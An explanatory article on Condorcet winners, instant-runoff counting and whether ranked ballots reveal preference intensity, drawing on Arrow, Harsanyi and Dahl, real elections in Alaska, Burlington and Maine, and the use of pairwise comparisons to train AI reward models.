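# Weak Condorcet winners and inferring preference intensity from rankings

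## Ranked ballots, Condorcet winners and reward models

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat each of the other candidates in a two-way vote. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the idea. Finding such a candidate requires knowing how voters order all the candidates, so the idea belongs to elections with ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of few voters, and writers on voting reform sometimes call such a candidate a weak Condorcet winner. Some advocates of instant-runoff voting, a rival way of counting the same ballots, take the shortage of first choices as a sign that nobody cares much for the candidate. Others answer that a ranking shows only the order of a voter's preferences, not their strength.

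Preference intensity is how much better one option is than another to a given person. The dispute over whether rankings can reveal it has a newer form in machine learning. Developers of AI language models ask people which of two responses is better, then use the answers to build a system that gives every response a numerical score. It is not obvious what the size of such a score can mean.

### Rankings and head-to-head counts

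A ranking orders options from best to worst without showing how far apart they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ranking by three conditions. Of any two candidates, one must be ranked above the other. A voter who ranks Y above W and W above Z must also rank Y above Z. No candidate can be ranked above itself. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings.

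A head-to-head count takes two of the candidates and sets the rest aside. Write N(X, Y) for the number of voters who rank X above Y. Then X beats Y if N(X, Y) is larger than N(Y, X), and X is the Condorcet winner if X beats every other candidate. Each complete ballot adds exactly one vote to one side of each pair, whether the two candidates sit next to each other on it or at opposite ends. (Real voters often leave candidates off. The winner of a pair may then have the support of fewer than half of all voters, which is why the definition asks for more voters in favour than against and does not ask for a majority of the electorate.)

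In this example, 100 voters sincerely rank three candidates, Left, Centre and Right. The table shows their ballots and which candidate each group supports in each pair.

| Voters | Ranking | Centre or Left? | Centre or Right? | Left or Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Left, Centre, Right | Left | Centre | Left |
| 45 | Right, Centre, Left | Centre | Right | Right |
| 6 | Centre, Left, Right | Centre | Centre | Left |
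| 4 | Centre, Right, Left | Centre | Centre | Right |
| Result | | Centre 55, Left 45 | Centre 55, Right 45 | Left 51, Right 49 |

Centre beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, though only ten of the 100 voters rank it first. Its two majorities are made up mostly of different people. Those ten voters are in both, but the other 45 are voters who rank Right first when Centre faces Left, and voters who rank Left first when it faces Right.

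### When no Condorcet winner exists

Condorcet showed that an election may have no Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin (2025), who argue for electing Condorcet winners, give an example with 100 voters and candidates x, y and z. In it, 35 voters rank the candidates x, y, z; 34 rank them y, z, x; and 31 rank them z, x, y. So x beats y by 66 to 34, y beats z by 69 to 31, and z beats x by 65 to 35. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which every candidate loses to another. Any rule for electing the Condorcet winner needs a fallback for such cases.

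Cycles seem to be rare in practice. Foley and Maskin cite Graham-Squire and McCune's survey of 185 American ranked-ballot elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. All but two had a Condorcet winner. A candidate with a majority of first choices is automatically a Condorcet winner, so leaving out elections with such a candidate makes the test harder. They also cite Stephanopoulos, who found one exception among 155 comparable elections in New South Wales. None of these elections used a Condorcet rule, though, and such a rule might have drawn different candidates or given voters different reasons to misreport their preferences.

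Part of the explanation is that many elections fall roughly along a line from left to right. Preferences are called single-peaked if each voter, moving away from her favourite in either direction along the line, likes each successive candidate less. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, the favourite of the median voter. All 100 ballots in the Left–Centre–Right example fit this pattern, and the median voter is one of the ten who put Centre first. Centre beats Left with the votes of those ten and the Right supporters, and beats Right with the votes of the same ten and the Left supporters. Black's theorem doesn't require many voters to be near the middle, so a candidate with ten first choices can beat each of two candidates with 45.

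### The instant-runoff count

Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, counts the same ballots differently. If one candidate has more than half of the first choices, that candidate wins. Otherwise, officials remove the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfer each of those ballots to its next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. Australia, Maine, Alaska and many American cities use it.

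In the example, Left has 45 first choices, Right has 45 and Centre has 10. No candidate has more than 50, so IRV eliminates Centre. Six of its ballots pass to Left and four to Right, and Left wins by 51 to 49, although 55 of the 100 voters rank Centre above Left.

The ten Centre voters' second choices settled this result. If two of the six who put Left second had put Right second instead, Right would have won by 51 to 49, and Centre's two head-to-head victories would have been unchanged. The other 90 voters all put Centre second, but the IRV count never used their second choices because Left and Right both survived to the last round. If all 90 had put Centre last, Left would still have won by 51 to 49, but Centre would have lost both of its head-to-head contests by 90 to 10.

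The result does not depend on an even split between Left and Right. In an example from Foley and Maskin, 45 per cent of voters rank Red first, 30 per cent Blue and 25 per cent Purple. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30, but IRV eliminates Purple first and elects Red. The same thing happened in the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives, where the Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but IRV elected the Democrat Mary Peltola.

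The 100 ballots do not show how much the 90 voters who rank Centre second like Centre. An IRV advocate may point to Centre's ten first choices and argue that the other 90 voters merely put up with Centre as a fallback. A defender of Centre may point out that all 90 rank Centre above the candidate they like least, perhaps far above. Both readings make assumptions about the strength of voters' preferences, which the ballots do not record.

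The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists intensity among the things that one cannot infer directly from a voter's order of preference. Many ballots together might still be indirect evidence of how strongly voters prefer one option to another, as might ballots combined with an assumption about how voters arrive at their rankings. Whether they are depends on what the assumption is and whether it is true.

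### From annotators' comparisons to scores

Training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, poses a similar problem. Developers want helpful responses but cannot write down a formula for helpfulness, so they train the models using people's comparisons of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and some of them worked as annotators, ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, much as a head-to-head count splits a ballot. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number. Training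 adjusts the reward model until the response the annotator preferred tends to score higher. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the chance of preferring one response to the difference between the two scores.

The language model then writes responses to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and hard optimisation can raise it without producing responses people prefer. Leading models now go through many rounds of several kinds of training, and AI systems supply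 many of the comparisons that people once made, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

Annotators, like voters, supply rankings, and their rankings often differ. The training annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Some annotation forms also ask how strongly a person prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale. But Lambert notes that in early work with such a scale, developers kept only which response was preferred when they trained the reward model.

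A head-to-head count and an IRV count both produce a winner and some numbers of voters, while a reward model produces scores. The sizes of the differences between scores matter because the language model is trained towards a high average. Ignoring the penalty for drift and assuming all prompts have equal weight, a gain of two points on one prompt outweighs a loss of half a point on each of three others. The annotators' rankings, however, did not record how large any difference was. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted preferences. OpenAI's researchers shifted their scores so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero.

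## What preference intensity is and what a ranking leaves out

Economists represent how good an option is for a person by a number called its utility. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences between them are too. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defines the two by the comparisons they allow. With ordinal utility, one can say that a person is better off in one situation than in another, and with cardinal utility, one can also say that she gains more from one change than from another. Claims about preference intensity concern the sizes of such gains and losses, so they need cardinal utility.

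### One ranking, many utilities

A ranking gives the order of a person's utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a voter ranks Left, Centre, Right, and her utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Her gap from Left to Centre is as large as her gap from Centre to Right. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 0.25 and 0, which keeps the order but makes the first gap three times the second. Applying any strictly increasing function f to a voter's utilities U also preserves their order, so a sincere voter with utilities f(U) fills in the same ballot as one with utilities U.

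Cardinal utilities allow far fewer changes. You can only multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This changes the zero and the unit, but a gap that was twice as large as another stays twice as large.

The table gives utilities for three voters who all rank Left first, Centre second and Right third. It assumes for now that one unit of utility means the same for every voter.

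| Voter | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cara | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Ann, Ben and Cara all rank Left first, Centre second and Right third, so their ballots are identical. Ann is nearly as happy with Centre as with Left, while Ben thinks Centre is almost as bad as Right. The gap between Left and Centre is a tenth of the gap between Left and Right for Ann, and nine tenths for Ben. Cara spaces the candidates exactly as Ben does, but the election matters ten times as much to her. This last difference needs different evidence, because it compares one person's gaps with another person's rather than with that same person's other gaps.

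Harsanyi points out that anyone who can compare gaps across people can also compare gaps within each person. Someone who can measure each of Ann's gaps against Ben's can use Ben's to compare Ann's with each other. The reverse does not hold, since someone could know exactly how Ben and Cara each space the candidates without knowing which of them cares more.

### What choices between lotteries add

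John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get cardinal utilities from choices involving risk. If a person's choices between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Ann can choose either Centre for certain or a lottery that gives Left with probability p and Right otherwise. If her utility is 1 for Left and 0 for Right, the lottery has an expected utility of p. She values Centre at 0.9, so she takes the lottery only if p is above 0.9. Ben takes it whenever p is above 0.1. The probability at which a voter switches to the lottery is the voter's utility for Centre on a scale from 0 to 1.

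Harsanyi describes a more general test, which uses only 50–50 lotteries. To find out whether a person's gain in moving from A to B is larger than her gain in moving from C to D, ask whether she prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between D and A. She does if

½U(B) + ½U(C) > ½U(D) + ½U(A),

which rearranges to

U(B) − U(A) > U(D) − U(C).

Neither test distinguishes Ben from Cara. Cara's utilities are ten times Ben's, so every lottery's expected utility is ten times as large for her, but they rank the lotteries in the same order and both switch at p = 0.1. Any positive multiple of a person's utilities predicts the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices which multiple is right for comparing that person with someone else.

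Some writers doubt that lotteries measure intensity even within one person. Harsanyi cites the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls as objecting that these utilities express only attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. A voter who hates risk might accept Centre for certain even though she likes it much less than Left. Harsanyi rejected this objection. Either way, a ranked ballot offers no lotteries, so a voter can't use it to show where she would switch.

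### The same ballots under different utilities

In the earlier example of 100 voters, 45 rank Left first, 45 rank Right first and ten rank Centre first. Suppose each voter has a utility of 1 for her first choice and 0 for her last. Suppose also that the 90 voters who rank Centre second value it at m, a number between 0 and 1, and, for simplicity, that the ten Centre voters value their second choice at about 0. Centre's total utility is then 10 + 90m, while Left and Right have about 45 each. Centre has the highest total if 10 + 90m is more than 45, so m must be above 35/90, or about 0.39.

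| Value of m | Centre's total | Left's total (Right's is the same) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 45 | Left and Right |
| 0.3 | 37 | 45 | Left and Right |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | Centre |
| 0.9 | 91 | 45 | Centre |

If the 90 voters differ in how much they like Centre, the same formula holds with m as the average value they give it. How much the ten Centre voters like their second choices makes little difference. Even if they valued those candidates at nearly 1, Left's total would rise only to about 51 and the threshold to about 0.46.

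The ballots are the same whether m is 0.1 or 0.9, so Centre remains the Condorcet winner and IRV still elects Left. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner picks a candidate with less than half of Left's total when m is 0.1, while IRV picks one with about half of Centre's total when m is 0.9. Because the rankings are identical, no rule that uses only them can guarantee electing the candidate with the highest total in both cases.

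The calculation also assumes that every voter has the same amount at stake between the best candidate and the worst, because it runs each voter's scale from 0 to 1. Ben and Cara would therefore count equally. If m stays at 0.1 but the election matters four times as much to the ten Centre voters as to everyone else, Centre's total becomes 40 + 9 = 49, which is more than Left's 45. If m stays at 0.9 but the election matters twelve times as much to the 45 Left voters as to everyone else, Left's total rises to 540 and Centre's only to 536.5.

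The scale also depends on which candidates are running. Suppose m is 0.1 and a fourth candidate enters, whom the Left voters place ten times as far below Left as they place Right. On a new 0-to-1 scale, their utility for Left is still 1, but Centre moves from 0.1 to 0.91 and Right from 0 to 0.9. The gap between Left and Centre shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09, although these voters' feelings about both candidates haven't changed. One can defend the 0-to-1 scale on ethical grounds, as a way of giving each voter an equal say, but that argument provides no evidence about how much voters care.

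If there is no limit on how much a voter may have at stake, we can tell from rankings which of two options has the higher total only when all voters agree. If everyone ranks X above Y, X has the higher total however strong each voter's preference is. But if even one voter ranks Y above X, her preference could be strong enough to outweigh everyone else's.

### What a ranking does show about strength

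Rankings do contain some information about strength. Electowiki's *Ranked voting*, an article on a wiki about voting methods, observes that a voter who ranks X, Y, Z must prefer X to Z more strongly than she prefers X to Y or Y to Z. The reason is that the larger gap is made up of the two smaller ones:

U(X) − U(Z) = [U(X) − U(Y)] + [U(Y) − U(Z)].

Both terms on the right are positive, so their sum is larger than either of them.

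This does not fix the ratio between the gaps. The gap from X to Y, as a fraction of the gap from X to Z, can be anything between 0 and 1. For Ann, the gap from Left to Centre is a tenth of the gap from Left to Right, and for Ben it is nine tenths. With four candidates ranked W, X, Y, Z, the gap from W to Z is larger than the gap from X to Y, which lies inside it. But the ranking doesn't show whether the gap from W to X is larger than the gap from Y to Z, because neither contains the other. The observation also applies only within one voter's ballot. Cara's smallest gap, between Centre and Right, is as large as Ben's largest.

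Electowiki presents this as a logical contradiction in head-to-head counts, since they give the voter one full vote in each of the three contests even though her preferences cannot all be equally strong. But that would be a contradiction only if a vote were a measure of strength. A head-to-head count reports how many voters are on each side, and it can do so correctly however strongly they feel. The observation is better taken as a warning against reading a majority's margin as a quantity of enthusiasm. (The Borda count gives points that do add up along the ballot, but it does so by treating neighbouring candidates as equally spaced.)

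### Arrow's case for using only orders

Arrow began the modern theory of collective choice with *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), which leaves out preference intensity. He assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and therefore that a person's ordering of the options describes her tastes completely.

Arrow had practical reasons for starting there. Economists looking for a definition of the best outcome for society had run into the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. Many had adopted a weaker standard, under which an outcome is optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Arrow thought this too weak to guide policy. Abolishing a tax and redistributing income suitably might benefit everybody, but many redistributions would do that, and the standard gives no way to choose among them. He wanted to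 know whether individuals' orderings could produce a complete social ordering without any measure of utility.

Orderings are also clearly connected to behaviour. In Arrow's framework, a person's choices from every pair of options reveal her whole ordering, which determines what she would choose from any larger set. How strongly she prefers one option to another makes no difference to these choices. Economists who study consumers therefore have a good reason to do without cardinal utility, but this reason is weaker in elections. With three or more candidates, a voter may misreport her order to get a better result, so her true order is not directly observable either.

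Arrow also argued that society's choice should not depend on options that are unavailable. If a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, officials should be able to strike out the name and get the same result as if the candidate had never stood. Arrow derived from this a condition he called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires society's order of two options to depend only on how individuals order those two. If a voter's preference for X over Y grows from mild to passionate, she still ranks X above Y, so under IIA the social choice between X and Y cannot change.

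He illustrated this with a voting method common in clubs. Three voters rank four candidates, who get 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and one ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z is next with 8. Every voter ranks y below x, yet if y drops out and the others move up, x and z tie. Removing y brings x and z closer together on two of the three ballots, although those voters have not changed their minds. The point gap between x and z depends on how many candidates a voter ranks between them, as if that number measured the strength of the voter's preference.

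The example is an objection to estimating intensity from positions on a list, not to intensity itself. If we knew how much better x was than z for each voter, removing y would not change those amounts, as long as nobody then rescaled them to fit the remaining candidates.

Arrow then proved that with three or more options, no rule that turns individual orderings into a social ordering can satisfy IIA together with a few other mild-looking conditions, one of which rules out a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising way around this result is to go beyond orderings that cannot be compared between people and use richer information. That leaves the problem of where to get this information.

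### Harsanyi's case for comparing people

Harsanyi thought that economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's feelings, at least about ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He imagines deciding which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, and says he would certainly consider who would enjoy it most. Voters and officials make the same kind of comparison when they decide who should receive public help. Sceptics reply that these comparisons mean nothing because people can observe only their own minds. Harsanyi names the economist Lionel Robbins as an especially influential sceptic.

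Harsanyi's answer starts from the idea that two people in the same circumstances may get different utility because they differ in genes, upbringing and experience. Suppose one could list all the psychological characteristics that matter, and write R for a person's list and A for her circumstances. Her utility would then be V(A, R), where V expresses psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Nobody knows V in any detail. People estimate it when they put themselves in someone else's place, and they make mistakes, particularly about those from very different backgrounds. But an estimate can be wrong only if there is a fact to get wrong, so Harsanyi concludes that comparisons of utility between people are fallible but not meaningless.

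Adding up utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero. Raising all of Ben's utilities by 100 would raise every candidate's total by 100 without changing their order. Rawls, however, judged a society's economic arrangements by how well off they leave its worst-off members, which requires comparing people's levels of utility. If we applied that standard to the 100 voters and assumed their 0-to-1 scales showed real levels, Centre would win whenever m is above 0, because the worst-off voters get m under Centre and 0 under Left or Right. So even if people knew the intensities, they would still have to agree on how to use them before they could settle the choice.

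Harsanyi began his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by granting that the old picture of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not survived its critics. He then used the theory of lotteries to give the sum a new basis. Suppose that every individual's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Neither the theorem nor the voters' choices between lotteries can determine the weights, so someone still has to decide whether Cara's gaps count for ten times as much as Ben's.

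In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng tries to make comparisons of utility between people more definite by using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This increase could serve as a common unit, but only for those who accept that one person's smallest perceptible increase matters as much as another's. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that such comparisons are also legitimate in the theory of voting.

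Harsanyi admitted that it may be impossible to compare the strength of some people's preferences. He gave the example of people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very obscure form of abstract art that he did not enjoy, and said he might have no way to tell whether they were deceiving themselves. He believed that few public decisions depend on comparisons this hard. Even so, his method needs facts about each person's circumstances and psychology, and a secret ballot ranking three candidates doesn't contain them.

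### An intense minority and a mild majority

Political scientists came to the subject through majority rule. Dahl (1957), in *A Rejoinder*, defined the intensity problem as whether rules for social decisions can account for differences in intensity, for instance when most people slightly prefer one option and a minority passionately prefers another. If 51 voters each gain 0.1 from a proposal and the other 49 each lose 1, the proposal passes by majority vote, with a total gain of 5.1 and a total loss of 49.

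Robert Dahl had raised the problem a year earlier in his book *A Preface to Democratic Theory*. He wrote that even someone who finds majority rule reasonable when both sides care roughly equally might find it intolerable in a case like this. He also admitted that he was puzzled about what could justify a judgement of intensity, and Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, called this puzzlement peculiar. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem, including judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate. Either can protect a minority that hardly cares as easily as one that cares a great deal.

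Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two married couples deciding whether to spend the evening playing bridge, going to the cinema, listening to chamber music on the radio or talking. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr Smith, who is tired and has listened to chamber music all afternoon, badly wants to talk. Kendall and Carey report that some theorists find it obvious that he should get his way, even if the other three agree on something else, because this is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. His friends can see how strongly he feels, but a ranked ballot would record only that he put talking first.

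Kendall and Carey do not think a preference should win just because it is intense. They complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in such cases, although he does appeal to stability. Their own concern is cooperation, since a political system that gets less of it than it could will defeat its own purposes. On that view, the important fact about an intense minority is how its members will behave if they lose, rather than how much utility they would lose. They also doubt that opinion polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way useful to a political system.

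The contest between Centre and Left may or may not be a case of Dahl's problem. Of the 55 voters who prefer Centre, 45 rank Right first. If m is 0.1, each of those 45 gains only 0.1 from having Centre instead of Left, while each of the 45 Left voters loses 0.9, so a mostly mild majority outvotes an intense minority. If m is 0.9, each Right voter gains 0.9 and each Left voter loses only 0.1. The same uncertainty applies to the last round of the IRV count, where the 49 voters who prefer Right may care far more about the result than the 51 who prefer Left.

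## What makes a Condorcet winner weak

A critic would call Centre a weak Condorcet winner because only ten of the 100 voters put it first. Voting theorists use the same phrase for a candidate who loses no head-to-head contest but may tie some. One might also call a candidate weak for winning every contest narrowly. Having few first choices neither implies nor follows from tying contests or winning them narrowly.

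### Ties, narrow wins and few first choices

*Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers* (Barberà and Bossert, 2023) defines a weak Condorcet winner as a candidate X for whom N(X, Z) is at least as large as N(Z, X) for every other candidate Z. An ordinary Condorcet winner meets this condition, and so does a candidate who ties one or more contests and wins the rest. "Unbeaten" is a clearer name for such a candidate.

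Barberà and Bossert object to using this definition as a standard for voting rules. The matching definition of a weak Condorcet loser requires N(X, Z) to be no larger than N(Z, X) for every Z, and a tie satisfies both conditions. If one voter ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X, both candidates are weak winners and weak losers, so no rule can always choose a weak winner and never choose a weak loser. The problem can arise even when some contests have a clear result. In one of their examples, three voters rank X first and three rank X last, so X ties with each of three rivals. The rivals beat one another in a cycle, so X is the only weak winner and the only weak loser. Barberà and Bossert propose requiring a candidate to win at least one contest and lose none, because no candidate can meet both this condition and the matching one for losers, which is to lose at least one contest and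 win none.

Exact ties are unlikely in large elections, and impossible if an odd number of voters all rank every candidate. They matter more in small groups. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 22,309 polls from an online voting service and found an outright Condorcet winner in only 74 per cent. The polls that had one averaged 33 ballots, so ties may well explain why some of the others did not.

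The table gives three sets of 100 ballots in which candidate X would count as weak for different reasons.

| X's weakness | Ballots | X's first choices | X's head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie | 50 rank X, Y, Z; 50 rank Y, X, Z | 50 | Ties Y 50–50, beats Z 100–0 |
| Narrow wins | 51 rank X, Y, Z; 49 rank Y, Z, X | 51 | Beats Y and Z by 51–49 |
| Few first choices | A, B, C and D each have 24 first choices, all with X second; 4 rank X first | 4 | Beats A, B, C and D by 76–24 |

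The candidate who ties Y has half the first choices and beats Z unanimously. The candidate with narrow wins has a majority of first choices and would win under IRV without transfers. The candidate with four first choices beats every rival by more than three to one, but IRV would eliminate this candidate in the first round.

The last example needs more than three candidates. With only three, having few first choices limits X's margins, because every voter who ranks a rival first prefers that rival to X. If X has 10 per cent of first choices, at least one of the two rivals has 45 per cent or more, so X can get at most 55 per cent against that rival. Centre's 55 to 45 wins are therefore as large as they can be when it has ten first choices and its two rivals split the rest equally. With more rivals, each can have fewer first choices, and X can beat all of them easily.

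Even a wide margin reflects only the number of voters on each side, so a large majority can have preferences as mild as those of the majority in Dahl's intensity problem. In the few-first-choices example, suppose that the 76 voters on X's side prefer X to A by only 0.1, while the 24 on A's side prefer A by 1, in units that are the same for everyone. Electing X instead of A changes total utility by 7.6 − 24 = −16.4, although X wins by 52 votes. Todd and Volić describe their method as rewarding a candidate for "the intensity of her wins", but this intensity is a share of these margins and does not measure how strongly voters prefer her.

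### Alaska's special election in August 2022

In Alaska, two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against the Democrat Mary Peltola. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the complete ballot counts and uses the case to defend IRV.

| First choice | Ballots | Second choices | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 (40.2%) | Begich 47,407; Palin 4,645 | 23,747 |
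| Palin | 58,973 (31.3%) | Begich 34,049; Peltola 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 (28.5%) | Palin 27,053; Peltola 15,467 | 11,290 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes, so IRV eliminated him. His ballots then passed to their second choices, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

Begich beats Peltola head to head by 87,859 votes to 79,451. His total is his 53,810 first choices plus the 34,049 Palin voters who put him second, and hers is her 75,799 first choices plus the 3,652 Palin voters who put her second. By the same method, Begich beats Palin by 101,217 votes to 63,618. He was weak in first choices, but both of his margins are larger than the 5,240 votes by which Peltola beat Palin in the last round to take the seat.

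The official results did not contain enough information for this calculation, as *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) points out. They left out the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters because the IRV count never used them. Researchers had to wait for the cast vote record, a file showing the rankings on every ballot.

Many ballots ranked only some of the candidates. Under the usual rule, a ballot that ranks only one of two candidates counts as preferring that one, and a ballot that ranks neither counts for neither. With three candidates, leaving one off is the same as ranking that candidate last. A ballot with only one name, which researchers call a bullet vote, doesn't count in the contest between the other two. In Alaska, 56,309 voters, or 30 per cent, cast bullet votes.

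The 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin had no effect on the comparison between Begich and Peltola, which Begich won by 8,408 votes. His 87,859 votes were 46.6 per cent of all ballots, so he beat Peltola without the support of most voters. Peltola's last-round total was also below half of all ballots, at 48.4 per cent. We don't know whether the Palin-only voters were indifferent between the other two, knew too little about them or refused to support either. For Peltola to beat Begich, about 70 per cent of them would have had to prefer her. Among Palin voters who gave a second choice, 90 per cent chose Begich.

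One way to fill in the missing rankings is to assume that voters who cast bullet votes would split in the same proportions as voters with the same first choice who ranked someone second. McCune and Wilson (2026) use this method in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* to compare real elections with simulated ones. Applied to Alaska, it would put Begich ahead of Peltola by about 107,070 to 81,512. But voters who rank only one candidate may differ from those who rank more, so these totals are estimates.

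Begich had 5,163 fewer first choices than Palin, and a small change in the right ballots would have made him the IRV winner too. Hyman and colleagues note that if 5,164 Palin voters had ranked Peltola first instead, IRV would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Gaining first choices would therefore have made Peltola lose the seat. This holds if, for instance, all 5,164 had ranked only Palin, because Peltola's total against Begich would then have risen to 84,615, still below his 87,859.

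### Burlington's mayoral election in 2009

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The leading three were Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. Slatky reports in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, an article for the advocacy group FairVote, that Montroll had 22 per cent of the first choices. After IRV eliminated the two weakest candidates and transferred their ballots, Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554, or 29 per cent. Montroll was then eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061.

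Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. As in Alaska, both of the Condorcet winner's margins (590 and 929) were larger than the IRV winner's margin in the last round (252).

Subtracting the three-way totals from the head-to-head totals shows where Montroll's extra support came from. Against Kiss, Montroll gained about 1,510 of Wright's 3,294 voters and Kiss gained about 500, and the other 1,290 or so ranked neither. That last group was larger than Montroll's margin of 590, but Kiss would have needed about 73 per cent of it to overtake him, and the Wright voters who did express a preference favoured Montroll by three to one. Against Wright, Montroll gained about 2,040 of Kiss's voters and Wright gained about 370.

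Montroll and Begich had far more first choices than Centre in the 100-voter example. Each came last of three, but with more than a quarter of the votes. A Condorcet winner with only 10 per cent is possible in theory, but these two elections are not evidence of how voters would feel about one.

### Maine's primary in June 2026

IRV and head-to-head counts gave the same winner in Maine's Democratic primary for governor, but ranked the losers differently. Rosenman (2026), in *A ranked-choice election in Maine*, calculated the head-to-head results from the state's cast vote record. In the first round, Nirav Shah had 27 per cent, Hannah Pingree 23 per cent, and Troy Jackson and Shenna Bellows 21 per cent each. A fifth candidate had 8 per cent and was eliminated first. Bellows was eliminated next, with 47,049 votes to Jackson's 47,597. Jackson was then eliminated, and Pingree beat Shah in the final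 round by 111,750 to 86,950.

The percentages below are shares of all ballots, and the last column shows ballots that ranked neither candidate.

| Contest | Winner | Loser | Ranked neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingree beats Bellows | 44% | 41% | 14% |
| Pingree beats Shah | 50% | 39% | 10% |
| Pingree beats Jackson | 52% | 33% | 14% |
| Bellows beats Shah | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| Bellows beats Jackson | 48% | 33% | 19% |
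| Shah beats Jackson | 50% | 37% | 13% |

Pingree was the Condorcet winner, despite having fewer first choices than Shah. Bellows was eliminated before Jackson and Shah, but she would have beaten either of them head to head, and she came closer to beating Pingree than they did. If 549 of Jackson's supporters had moved elsewhere, Bellows would have survived the round in which she was eliminated.

The order of the losers mattered a few weeks later, when the state party needed a new candidate for the US Senate and Shah, Jackson and Bellows were all contenders. News reports called Shah the runner-up in the primary, which he was in the IRV count, but Bellows was second in the head-to-head comparisons. A candidate's finishing position under IRV depends on who else is still in the race at each stage, so it is a poor guide to which of two losing candidates more voters preferred.

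### How often IRV passes over a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner who reaches the last round of an IRV count must win it, because that round is a head-to-head contest. A Condorcet winner can therefore lose under IRV only by being eliminated earlier. With three candidates, as McCune and Wilson note, this happens exactly when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. Barring ties, a Condorcet winner who loses a three-way race must therefore have less than a third of the first choices.

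*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) found that IRV almost always chose the Condorcet winner. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) put the failure rate at 1.1 per cent. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covered about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political contests in the United States, Australia and Scotland, and concluded that choosing between IRV and a Condorcet rule would make little practical difference.

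This kind of percentage, like those in the surveys of Condorcet cycles, depends on how many elections with a first-choice majority the researchers include, because IRV and Condorcet rules always elect the same candidate in those elections. Of the 421 American elections in Fox and Bruyns's data, 228 had a first-choice majority.

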